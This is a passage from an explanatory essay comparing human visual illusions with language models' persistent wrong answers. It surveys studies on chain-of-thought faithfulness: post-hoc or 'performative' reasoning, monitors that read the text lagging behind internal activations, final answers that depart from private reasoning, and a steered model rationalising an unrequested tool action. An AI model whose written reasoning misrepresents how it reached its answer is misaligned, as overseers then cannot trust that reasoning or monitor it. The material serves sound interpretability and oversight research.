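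Only some of this evidence counts against learning in general. The dots and curves are a problem only for the carpentry explanation, since people might instead learn a suitable rule from natural scenes. The newly sighted children are harder to explain by learning, because they had almost no time to learn anything by looking. Helmholtz had cited patients like them as evidence that we learn to see. He could still reply that these children learnt the rule by touch before the operation, but years of looking at corners can't be the explanation.

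Even an inborn illusion might grow stronger or weaker with experience. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* measured how far children misjudged four figures, including the Müller-Lyer. Their average error was 20.1% in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. The size of the error varied, but none of the three groups was close to the near-total immunity that Segall's team reported for the San.

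### Newer evidence from Namibia

The case that experience shapes perception now rests more on other illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment on the Development of the Ebbinghaus Illusion* tested 336 people in Britain and Namibia. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, but children in remote villages of the Himba, a traditionally semi-nomadic people, showed none until 9 or 10. The illusion was still weaker among villagers in adulthood. It was also weaker among villagers than among Namibians growing up in the nearest town, so the difference is less likely to be simply one between Africans and Europeans.

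The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern that contains both rectangles and circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba villagers saw only circles or saw circles first. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the British and Americans saw only rectangles, and 48% of the villagers saw only circles.

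Both shapes in the Coffer pattern are there, so it shows that groups can differ greatly in what they notice first, not that a mistaken appearance can persist. The café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to slope, is closer to the Müller-Lyer. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* included it among several figures in which rural Namibians often didn't see what was obvious to British and American participants. Most of the villagers saw the lines as parallel.

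Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared British and American city dwellers with people from a Namibian town and from rural villages. They found large differences even in how people see partly hidden shapes, the ability that Pylyshyn had used to show that vision follows its own fixed rules. They present their results as evidence against Amir and Firestone. But the two positions are compatible if the Müller-Lyer illusion is largely inborn and the café wall illusion is not.

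It is less clear which part of these people's experience matters. Villagers and city dwellers differ in their buildings, but also in schooling and in how used they are to looking at pictures and answering questions about them. Rivers already worried that translation problems might explain some of his results. Literacy seems not to be the cause. The large study described in PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found that learning to read had no effect on the illusions, though it does change how people process faces and mirror images.

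### What a comparison with models can assume

The Müller-Lyer illusion is an extreme case of resistance to argument. Even Lupyan's evidence leaves it intact, so a comparison with models can assume that some human illusions persist however often the person hears a correct argument. It can't assume this of perception in general, since a few words are enough to make many people see a flat pattern as a letter. A model would therefore be no less like a human perceiver for giving up some wrong answers under argument and keeping others. In the backpack studies, participants changed their answers to suit the experimenter. Similarly, when a model changes its answer after someone objects, the objection may have altered only what the model reports.

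Whether experience can change perception is less certain. Upbringing probably affects how strongly people see some illusions, and may determine whether they see others at all, but nearly all of this evidence compares people who grew up in different places. Retraining a model is more like moving an adult from Evanston to a Himba village for ten years and then showing them the café wall illusion again. Without such an experiment, we can't tell from the human evidence whether a stubborn answer that disappears with retraining makes a model more or less like a person.

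## How often does a model's wrong answer survive its own reasoning?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney. They ask again, telling it to reason first, and it still answers Sydney. The reasoning might wrongly place the federal parliament in Sydney and conclude that Sydney is the capital. Or it might correctly place the parliament in Canberra, and the model might answer Sydney anyway.

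A model's wrong answer can survive correct reasoning, or reasoning that goes wrong in the answer's favour. Only the first case resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, where the lines still look unequal to a viewer who has correctly measured them as equal. The second is more like a viewer misreading the ruler to match what they saw, and the reasoning can't correct the mistake because it contains it. An experiment that compares a model's answers before and after reasoning, but ignores the reasoning itself, will count both cases together.

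### The same questions with and without reasoning

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked models to answer each question immediately and also to solve it with a full chain of thought. They then took the questions that a model got wrong without reasoning and counted how often it gave the same wrong answer with reasoning.

They used three tests. MMLU-Pro covers academic knowledge in 14 fields. MuSR consists of stories with a problem to solve, such as how to divide the work at a clinic whose skilled diagnostician keeps losing records. DetectBench has puzzles with clues that are easy to miss. The models were two versions of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, one with 8 billion weights and one with 80 billion. Per 100 questions, the results were roughly as follows:

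| Model and test | Wrong without reasoning | Same wrong answer with reasoning | Share of errors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 52 | 14 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSR | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, DetectBench | 44 | 15 | 36% |
| Qwen3 80B, MMLU-Pro | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| Qwen3 80B, MuSR | 38 | 22 | 59% |
| Qwen3 80B, DetectBench | 39 | 14 | 35% |

Out of 100 MuSR questions, Qwen3-8B got 42 wrong at first and repeated about 26 of those wrong answers after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy only from 58% to 60% on this test, compared with 48% to 71% on MMLU-Pro. The larger model made fewer errors at first but was about as likely to repeat them.

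The MuSR figure looks worse than it is, because a model is more likely to repeat an error by chance when a question has few options. The clinic question has three options, two of them wrong. If a model's reasoning never corrected an error and it picked at random among the wrong options each time, it would repeat its error half the time. On an MMLU-Pro question with ten options, it would do so about one time in nine, or 11%. These rates overestimate repetition by chance, since reasoning did correct many answers. Even so, MuSR's 62% is not far above 50%, while MMLU-Pro's 26% is more than twice 11%. MMLU-Pro may well be the better evidence that errors persist, despite its lower figure.

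If the model could see its first answer while it reasoned, it may have been defending that answer. Shen and Yao's description of the procedure doesn't mention showing the model its earlier answer, and another of their results suggests that a wrong answer can persist without this. They had models answer each question 20 times with reasoning and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to cluster on one option, and on many questions they were all the same. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

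A question with one tempting wrong option would produce this pattern. The model would choose that option in each new attempt and also in its immediate answer, without either influencing the other. This still resembles Helmholtz's pressed eye, where the glow appears in the same place every time. But here reasoning would help produce the error, whereas the physiologist's reasoning about the pressed eye is correct.

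### Does the model favour its first answer?

A model that sticks to its first answer should choose it when given the option. Shen and Yao tested something close to this with Qwen3-8B. They took the answer the model would have given at a confident point partway through its reasoning and compared it with its final answer. The two differed on about a fifth of the MuSR questions. They then had the model choose between the two answers, balancing the order and not labelling which came later.

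Qwen3-8B picked the later answer 97.7% of the time on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro, even when the later answer was worse. The published percentages imply that exactly one of the two answers was right on 34 MuSR questions, and that the earlier answer was the right one on 18 of them. The model didn't choose the earlier answer on any of those 18.

In one of the paper's examples, from a mathematics test, a model's answer changes from right to wrong as it reasons. The problem is to find the smallest value of (x³ + 2y³ + 4z³)/xyz when x, y and z are positive. Partway through, a Qwen3 model would have answered 6, which is correct. It then argued that the minimum must occur where x, y and z are equal, which gave it a final answer of 7. The minimum actually occurs where x³, 2y³ and 4z³ are equal, which requires x, y and z to differ.

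Unlike an illusion, which persists against better reasoning, a correct answer here gave way to a worse argument because that argument came later or was longer. When Shen and Yao showed both lines of reasoning in full to three models from other companies, those models also favoured the later answer more than 90% of the time. With summaries of about equal length, the figure fell to 70% on MuSR and 62% on MMLU-Pro, so length seems to matter a good deal. So the model doesn't favour its own early judgment, and models that didn't do the reasoning share its preference for the later answer.

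### Asking other models

Shen and Yao's remedy is to have three models from other companies solve the question from scratch whenever the midway and final answers differ. These models see neither answer. If two of them agree on a different answer, the method uses that one. Otherwise, it uses whichever of the original two got more votes.

This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over seven tests from 72.5% to 75.0%, and its accuracy on MuSR from 60% to 63.5%. To test whether using different models mattered, Shen and Yao replaced the panel with three copies of Qwen3-8B. The copies did far worse on two tests that require combining facts from several texts. On one of these, the mixed panel settled 14 of 26 disagreements correctly and the copies settled 5. But on MuSR, where errors persisted most, the mixed panel was hardly better than the copies, settling 24 of 43 disagreements correctly compared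 with 22.

The comparison with copies also doesn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using stronger ones. At least one panel member, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, was much larger than Qwen3-8B, and a stronger solver would help even if it made similar kinds of mistakes. The panel still added 2.5 points on MuSR when it helped a model with 80 billion weights. This is some evidence that difference contributes, but the gain is only five questions out of 200.

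For the present purpose, the remedy has a more basic limitation because it uses the panel only when the midway and final answers disagree. If a model gives the same wrong answer at both points, the procedure returns that answer without using the panel, which is therefore least likely to review the most persistent errors.

Shen and Yao also trained Qwen3-8B further on its own correct solutions. This raised its MuSR score to 63.5%, the same as with the panel, but lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 71.4% to 68.6%. This experiment is a weak test of whether training can remove a persistent error, because a model has few correct solutions to learn from on the questions it keeps getting wrong.

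### When the reasoning supports another answer

Finding the cases that look like illusions requires reading the reasoning. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 65,000 pieces of reasoning from six models in six languages. The questions were multiple choice and mostly about history and politics. The researchers removed each final answer, translated the reasoning into English where necessary, and had another language model judge which option it supported. They counted a mismatch if the reasoning supported a different option from the one the original model chose, or didn't clearly support any.

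In English, mismatches were rare, at between 0.9% and 3.1% of all responses, depending on the model. In Korean they ranged from 8.5% to 13.3%. Among wrong answers alone, the rates were higher:

| Model | English, wrong answers | Korean, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning on | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning off | 8.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.6% | 22.3% |
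| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.9% | 28.1% |

Even for the worst model in English, then, the reasoning supported the wrong answer in about seven out of eight cases. Some of that reasoning may have been adjusted to fit an answer the model already had, and some may have contained an error, such as a wrong date. Either way, it doesn't resemble the reasoning of Helmholtz's astronomer, which is right. At most, the remaining cases resemble his, but they also include reasoning that supported no particular answer.

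Shen and Yao's DetectBench results include an example of inconclusive reasoning. Three members of a royal family have to escape from a tower using a cannonball and two baskets on a rope, and the baskets mustn't differ too much in weight. A Qwen3 model worked through the option in which the daughter goes down first, with the cannonball as counterweight, and got stuck on how the son would follow. It wrote that its analysis was "not fully clear" but chose that option, which was correct. The mismatch between reasoning and answer did no harm, as in the triangle problem where a model wrote down a wrong hypotenuse and carried on with the right one.

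The individual rates are rough estimates. Ovalle and colleagues checked the judging model against two human readers, and on 24 cases where the humans agreed, it chose the same option as they did in 62.5%. The true rate of mismatches could be higher, because the judging model may have classified reasoning as supporting the answer where people found it inconclusive. It could also be lower, because translation may have garbled some of the Korean reasoning and created mismatches that weren't in the original. The gap between languages is large enough that translation probably doesn't explain all of it.

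The share of open contradictions also depends heavily on the task. All of Claude Sonnet 4's errors on the seven-step logic problems were open contradictions, probably because each step only required looking up a row in a table and the model rarely went wrong before the end. On a history question, the model has to supply the facts in its reasoning, so much more can go wrong along the way.

More recent models seldom contradict themselves in what they show the user. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 2,415 questions about images to 25 models that can answer either directly or after separate reasoning. An automated judge looked for claims in the final response that couldn't all be true. It found such contradictions in 0.14% of GPT-5.5's responses with reasoning on and 0.75% with it off. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.44% and 1.18%. Size made a large difference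 among the Qwen3.5 models. With reasoning on, the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, contradicted itself in 34% of its responses, and the one with 27 billion did so in 0.17%.

Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke bad responses, so contradictions are probably rarer still in ordinary use. Their judge also tended to flag too many contradictions. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with only a little more than half of those it flagged. But the comparison excluded the models' separate reasoning, so a model that concluded Canberra in private and then told the user Sydney would not have counted as contradicting itself. The figures show that the best models almost never contradict themselves visibly, as older and smaller models do, but they don't measure how often the final response departs from the reasoning behind it.

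### Miscounting familiar things

Models that read images make an error that resembles an illusion in another way, because looking again hardly helps. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They asked five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the stripes or legs. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, but they were right only 17% of the time on altered ones, and 2% of the time on animals with an extra leg. Three-quarters of all their answers gave the number that was correct for the unaltered picture.

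Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.8%. Telling them instead to rely only on the image raised it to 18.9%. The researchers also showed o4-mini, another OpenAI model, examples of animals with extra legs along with the correct counts. The examples didn't help either, and some of its replies expressed doubt that they were labelled correctly.

Hiding the familiar object did help. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, for instance by cropping an animal picture to the legs, average accuracy rose to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above the altered logo, lowered it to 13%. So the models could count better than their answers suggested, at least when the picture contained fewer clues to its subject.

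A test on one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, located the problem more precisely. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95% of the time when it read the output of the part that processes the image, and 89% of the time when it read the last layer before the answer. Yet the model said "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The information needed for the right answer had reached the last layer but made almost no difference to the result. However, a probe can show only that the information is there, not that the model could use it.

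This looks like an answer that resists correct evidence, but the roles of knowledge and appearance are the reverse of those in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The models' general knowledge of pumas seems to override what is in the picture. Vo and colleagues found the same reversal with classic illusions. They drew six, including the Müller-Lyer, in the usual form and in altered versions that made the well-known answer false, for example by using circles that really did differ in size. The models answered correctly on 78% of the usual figures and 24% of the altered ones. GPT-4.1 scored 92% and 5%. Most of these models apparently recognized the illusion and gave the textbook answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and did better on the altered figures than on the usual ones.

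Among the models that reason before answering, accuracy on these pictures rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Harder pictures may have led to longer reasoning, so the length itself didn't necessarily cause the decline. In 36% of cases, o3 answered immediately, without reasoning.

### How much of this remains in 2026?

The near-total failure to notice added parts no longer seems typical. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 554 altered pictures, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The models averaged 49.5% correct when choosing from four options, and did about as well when they had to supply the number themselves. The rise from 17% isn't a clean measure of progress, because the pictures differ from Vo and colleagues' set, and five heads on a giraffe are probably easier to spot than a fifth leg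 on a puma.

The error itself has not gone away. People given at most 25 seconds per picture got 97.5% of the same pictures right. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, got 96.9% of the unaltered pictures right and 47.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers about altered pictures, 77% gave the ordinary number. Models made this error far more often when a part was missing than when one had been added. They gave the ordinary number about two-thirds of the time when an animal had lost a leg, and between a fifth and a third of the time when something had been added.

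Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so most of the errors remained. This is a fairer test than just asking the model to check again, because the warning gives it a reason to distrust the usual number. The warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting correctly.

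Turning on reasoning did no better, adding 3.8 points on average. The published figures don't show whether the models miscounted the parts in their reasoning or counted them correctly and still gave the ordinary number, which would be much closer to an illusion. The researchers ran this test only on four open models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off, so it is unknown how many of those two models' errors would survive reasoning.

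## Is the answer settled inside the model before the reasoning is written?

A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without reasoning may have settled on it before the reasoning began, or it may have made the same mistake independently while reasoning. Researchers can't tell which happened from the answer alone, so they try to predict the answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts, and then check whether the activity that predicts the answer also influences it.

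Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families (1.5 to 9 billion weights). The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of three objects. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activations at that colon, the last point before the model starts to reason.

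Their probe needs only averages and a subtraction. Each model first answered 500 questions of a kind with reasoning, and the researchers sorted the questions by the answer it ended up giving, right or wrong. The activations at the colon form a long list of numbers for each question. Averaging the lists for the questions that ended in yes gives μ(yes), and averaging the others gives μ(no). The probe is the difference between them:

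w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

This difference works like an arrow that points from the typical "no" state to the typical "yes" state. For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and the arrow:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A higher score means the model is more likely to end up saying yes. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

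Cox and colleagues used the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the scores work. The AUC is the probability that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a random question it goes on to answer "no". A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

For anachronisms and social questions, the AUC was about 0.99 or higher in every model. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Reasoning also helped most on the logic problems. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter version from 65% to 90% on logic, but only from 87% to 88% on anachronisms. If a model works out the answer as it writes, its internal state beforehand contains less information about that answer.

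### Pushing the answer the other way

A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. A probe could be like that, so Cox and colleagues also tried steering. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the arrow to the activations at one layer:

new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. The researchers started from questions that the model had got right, so every flip produced a wrong answer. Any large enough push can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model that guesses yes or no will change about half of its answers. They therefore also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the arrow. For every model and task, pushes along the arrow flipped more answers than random pushes did. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected least.

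The reasoning that came with the flipped answers went wrong in two ways that the researchers had predicted. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, which is confabulation in the sense used here. In one case it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so accepted a sentence it had correctly rejected before. At other times the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. The smallest Gemma wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then said it was implausible that limes are the cheapest. This looks much like Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes on the logic problems, except that here the researchers caused it.

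In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, another language model found 47 with invented premises only, 40 with true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the pushes got stronger, so some of the flips probably reflect general damage.

The push also continued while the model was writing its final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured the word "yes" or "no" directly. That would explain the limes case but not the one about Messi the basketball player. In the Messi case, though, the false premise might itself have produced the answer, which would mean the model was following its reasoning. Stopping the push just before the final answer would help to separate these possibilities, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

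### Taking the reasoning away, or replacing it

Two further tests changed the text and left the activations alone. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly with reasoning. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a "not", so that it supported the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models:

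| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social questions | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Reasoning can change answers that seem settled before it is written. Removing the reasoning changed 20% of answers or fewer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But misleading reasoning flipped more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probe could predict those answers almost perfectly in advance and the models hardly needed reasoning to reach them.

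Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms early but that the model holds it "defeasibly", meaning it stands unless something overturns it. Such an answer is more like the half-remembered actor's name than the Müller-Lyer illusion. Even when a probe finds an answer early, argument could still change it.

However, the substitution test used only correct original answers and incorrect new reasoning. It shows that correct early answers give way to bad arguments, but it leaves open whether a wrong early answer would withstand a good argument.

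The logic results from the removal test are also hard to reconcile with the other findings. Qwen 2.5's 3-billion-parameter version changed none of its 50 answers when the researchers removed its reasoning. Yet it answered only 72% of logic questions correctly when told to answer directly, compared with 83% with reasoning, and the probe could barely predict its answers before the reasoning was written. Cox and colleagues note that the prompt in the removal test still included worked examples with full reasoning, which may have made answering easier. The test may therefore understate how much these models normally rely on their reasoning.

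### Easy and hard questions

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, get extra training that rewards correct answers after long reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe reached 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model works out more of its answer in its written reasoning.

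Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written depends on the question. They studied the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

At points throughout the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe that combines the activations from all the tokens so far, since a simple probe on a single token did little better than chance. They also used forced answering, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. Finally, they used a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and reported which answer the text had indicated, if any.

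On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were mostly right from the beginning, long before the monitor could predict the answer. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as though it were working out an answer that its activations already contain. They measured this as the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rose during the reasoning. If the probe is right from the start, only the monitor's accuracy can rise much, and the difference is large. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where both rose at about the same rate. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the activations even on hard questions.

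"Performative" may be too harsh a word, because someone who recognizes a historical term at once and then checks the other three options would produce the same gap without performing for anyone. The early answers were good, since stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Some of the deliberation was genuine. On recall questions, signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking, were less than half as frequent in runs where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout as in the other runs. In one of the other runs, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. Then the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text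 and the probe switched to a different answer. Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after the shifts inside the model, so the text may have caused the change or merely reflected it.

Results from other kinds of task fall in between. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that reasoning improved a model's forecasting accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and that on 67% of questions the model gave the answer it usually reached by reasoning even when forced to answer immediately. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when four reasoning models decided whether to comply with a request, most stretches of reasoning left an early decision unchanged.

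### The sentence at which the answer settles

An answer that isn't there at the start can still settle long before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which this happens. They cut a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn, made it answer, and recorded its confidence. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, then that sentence contributes

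Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest contribution. Confidence usually jumped rather than crept up. In GPT-OSS 20B's runs on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the set of questions, and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. Before the boundary, models were sometimes confident of a different answer and then dropped it. They often kept hedging and rechecking afterward, but the answer stayed the same.

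To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems by up to five in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. That seems a little strong, since more than a quarter of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong.

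They also conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. The studies may not disagree, because Scalena and colleagues left out every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps. It also means that none of the right answers in Scalena and colleagues' data were available from the start.

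Two papers from May 2026 measured the delay in other ways. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, dispensed with a trained probe and computed the model's preference from its own probabilities:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with a yes at that point, and P(no) is the probability of a no. A δ of 2 means a preference of about 88% for yes. They counted the model as committed from the first point where it favoured its eventual answer at least that strongly and never switched again.

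Qwen3-4B had to write a short reply ending in a verdict. When asked whether four numbers add up to an even total, it committed to its verdict about 17 tokens before writing it, which happened on average at the 43rd token. When asked whether one sum is greater than another, it committed about 31 tokens before a verdict at the 37th token, almost as soon as it began to write. It got 16% of these comparisons wrong, and in most of those cases it had committed to the wrong verdict early.

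The other paper, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, covers nine open models and seven sets of questions. At each step, the researchers used the activations to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They checked whether this exceeded 30% and whether the text had reached that answer yet. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text continued. Replacing the text at such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

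That method tracks only the *correct* answer, so a model that settles on a wrong answer at the outset and argues for it to the end would never count as committed. We can therefore learn a good deal about redundant reasoning from the 58% figure, but very little about wrong answers that reasoning fails to correct.

### Is a forced answer a real one?

Several of these studies rely on the answer a model would give if it had to stop reasoning immediately. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, argue that early in the reasoning this answer is often a placeholder, produced only because someone asked for one. They stopped the same piece of reasoning at the same point and asked for the answer in two wordings. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third.

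A placeholder answer can look settled if the model keeps repeating it. Mo and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 1,500 times on mathematics problems and asked for its answer every 64 tokens. In 736 runs, the model repeated an answer that it later abandoned, and 84% of those runs ended with the right answer. Two people also read the reasoning in 134 cases where the model had repeatedly given a wrong answer partway through, and judged that it had settled on that answer in only a quarter of them.

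This weakens the case for early commitment more on hard problems than on easy ones, where the forced answers usually matched the final ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) provides a similar reason for caution about arithmetic. Probes could read the carried digits at the start of the reasoning, but the model's leading answer kept changing and usually became stable and correct only near the end.

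### What does the probe read?

A probe detects whatever separates its two groups of examples, which might be the topic or difficulty of the questions rather than a decision. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain what Cox and colleagues' probes detected, because it would separate yes from no only if one answer usually went with harder questions.

The published figures suggest that the probe tracks the model's own answer rather than the correct one. The smallest Gemma got 23% of the anachronism questions wrong, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that only detected whether a sentence contained an anachronism would have mispredicted the answers the model got wrong.

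The possibility that the probes detect only a question's topic is harder to rule out. Suppose a model calls a sentence anachronistic whenever it mentions modern technology. A probe that detected technology would then predict every answer, including the mistakes, without detecting any decision. Cox and colleagues partly accept this. They think their probes pick up general concepts such as implausibility, which settle the answer in the context of a particular question. They translated the probes' directions into the words the model associates with them, but the results were only mildly encouraging. For one model's "implausible" direction on sport, the top words included "unlikely", but also "marriage" and "schools".

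Steering addresses part of the objection. If adding the arrow changes the answer, the arrow doesn't merely track the answer the way a barometer's needle tracks the weather. But adding "technology" to the activations of the imagined model would change its answers too. So steering can show that something in the activations influences the answer, but not whether the model had already settled on an answer or only held evidence for one.

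Experiments on tool use have the same problem. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 in every test before the models had written any reasoning. However, some prompts offered no tools, and a probe that detected this would score well without reading any decision.

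Their steering results are stronger than those of Cox and colleagues for GPT-OSS 20B. At the highest strength, with reasoning on, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. Reasoning did not make decisions harder to reverse. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards using tools on one test, they reversed 62% of its decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off.

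The model often rationalized the new decision in its reasoning. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, it wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation, speculated about what the user might want, and set the volume to 100.

Steering sometimes fails even where a probe works. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ slightly by changing the activations, but this didn't reliably change the verdict. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a steering direction to improve accuracy, none of which had a consistent effect. Such failures are weak evidence either way, since the answer may depend on something a single added direction can't capture.

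A probe might also succeed by detecting the word the model is about to write. Reasoning often mentions several candidate answers, and just before the model names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidates. They took Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 97% of the time, against 23% by chance. The second was right 22% of the time, hardly better than its chance level of 19%.

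On general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B. The final answer was much easier to read than the option the model was about to mention, and it could be read even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. The possibility that a probe is only detecting the next word is less of a concern for Cox and colleagues, because they read the activations before any reasoning, when the final answer was usually still a few sentences away.

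### Early answers that are wrong

Most early answers in these studies are right, so they are poor examples of an illusion. Some are wrong, and a probe can read those too. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The readings came from throughout the reasoning, so they don't show that the errors were present before it started.

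*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studies one question that the same model, Qwen3-8B, nearly always gets wrong. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 attempts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Reasoning helped a little, since nine of the ten correct recommendations came with reasoning on.

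Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. Those 15 runs included five of the six in which the model then recommended driving. Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in the process.

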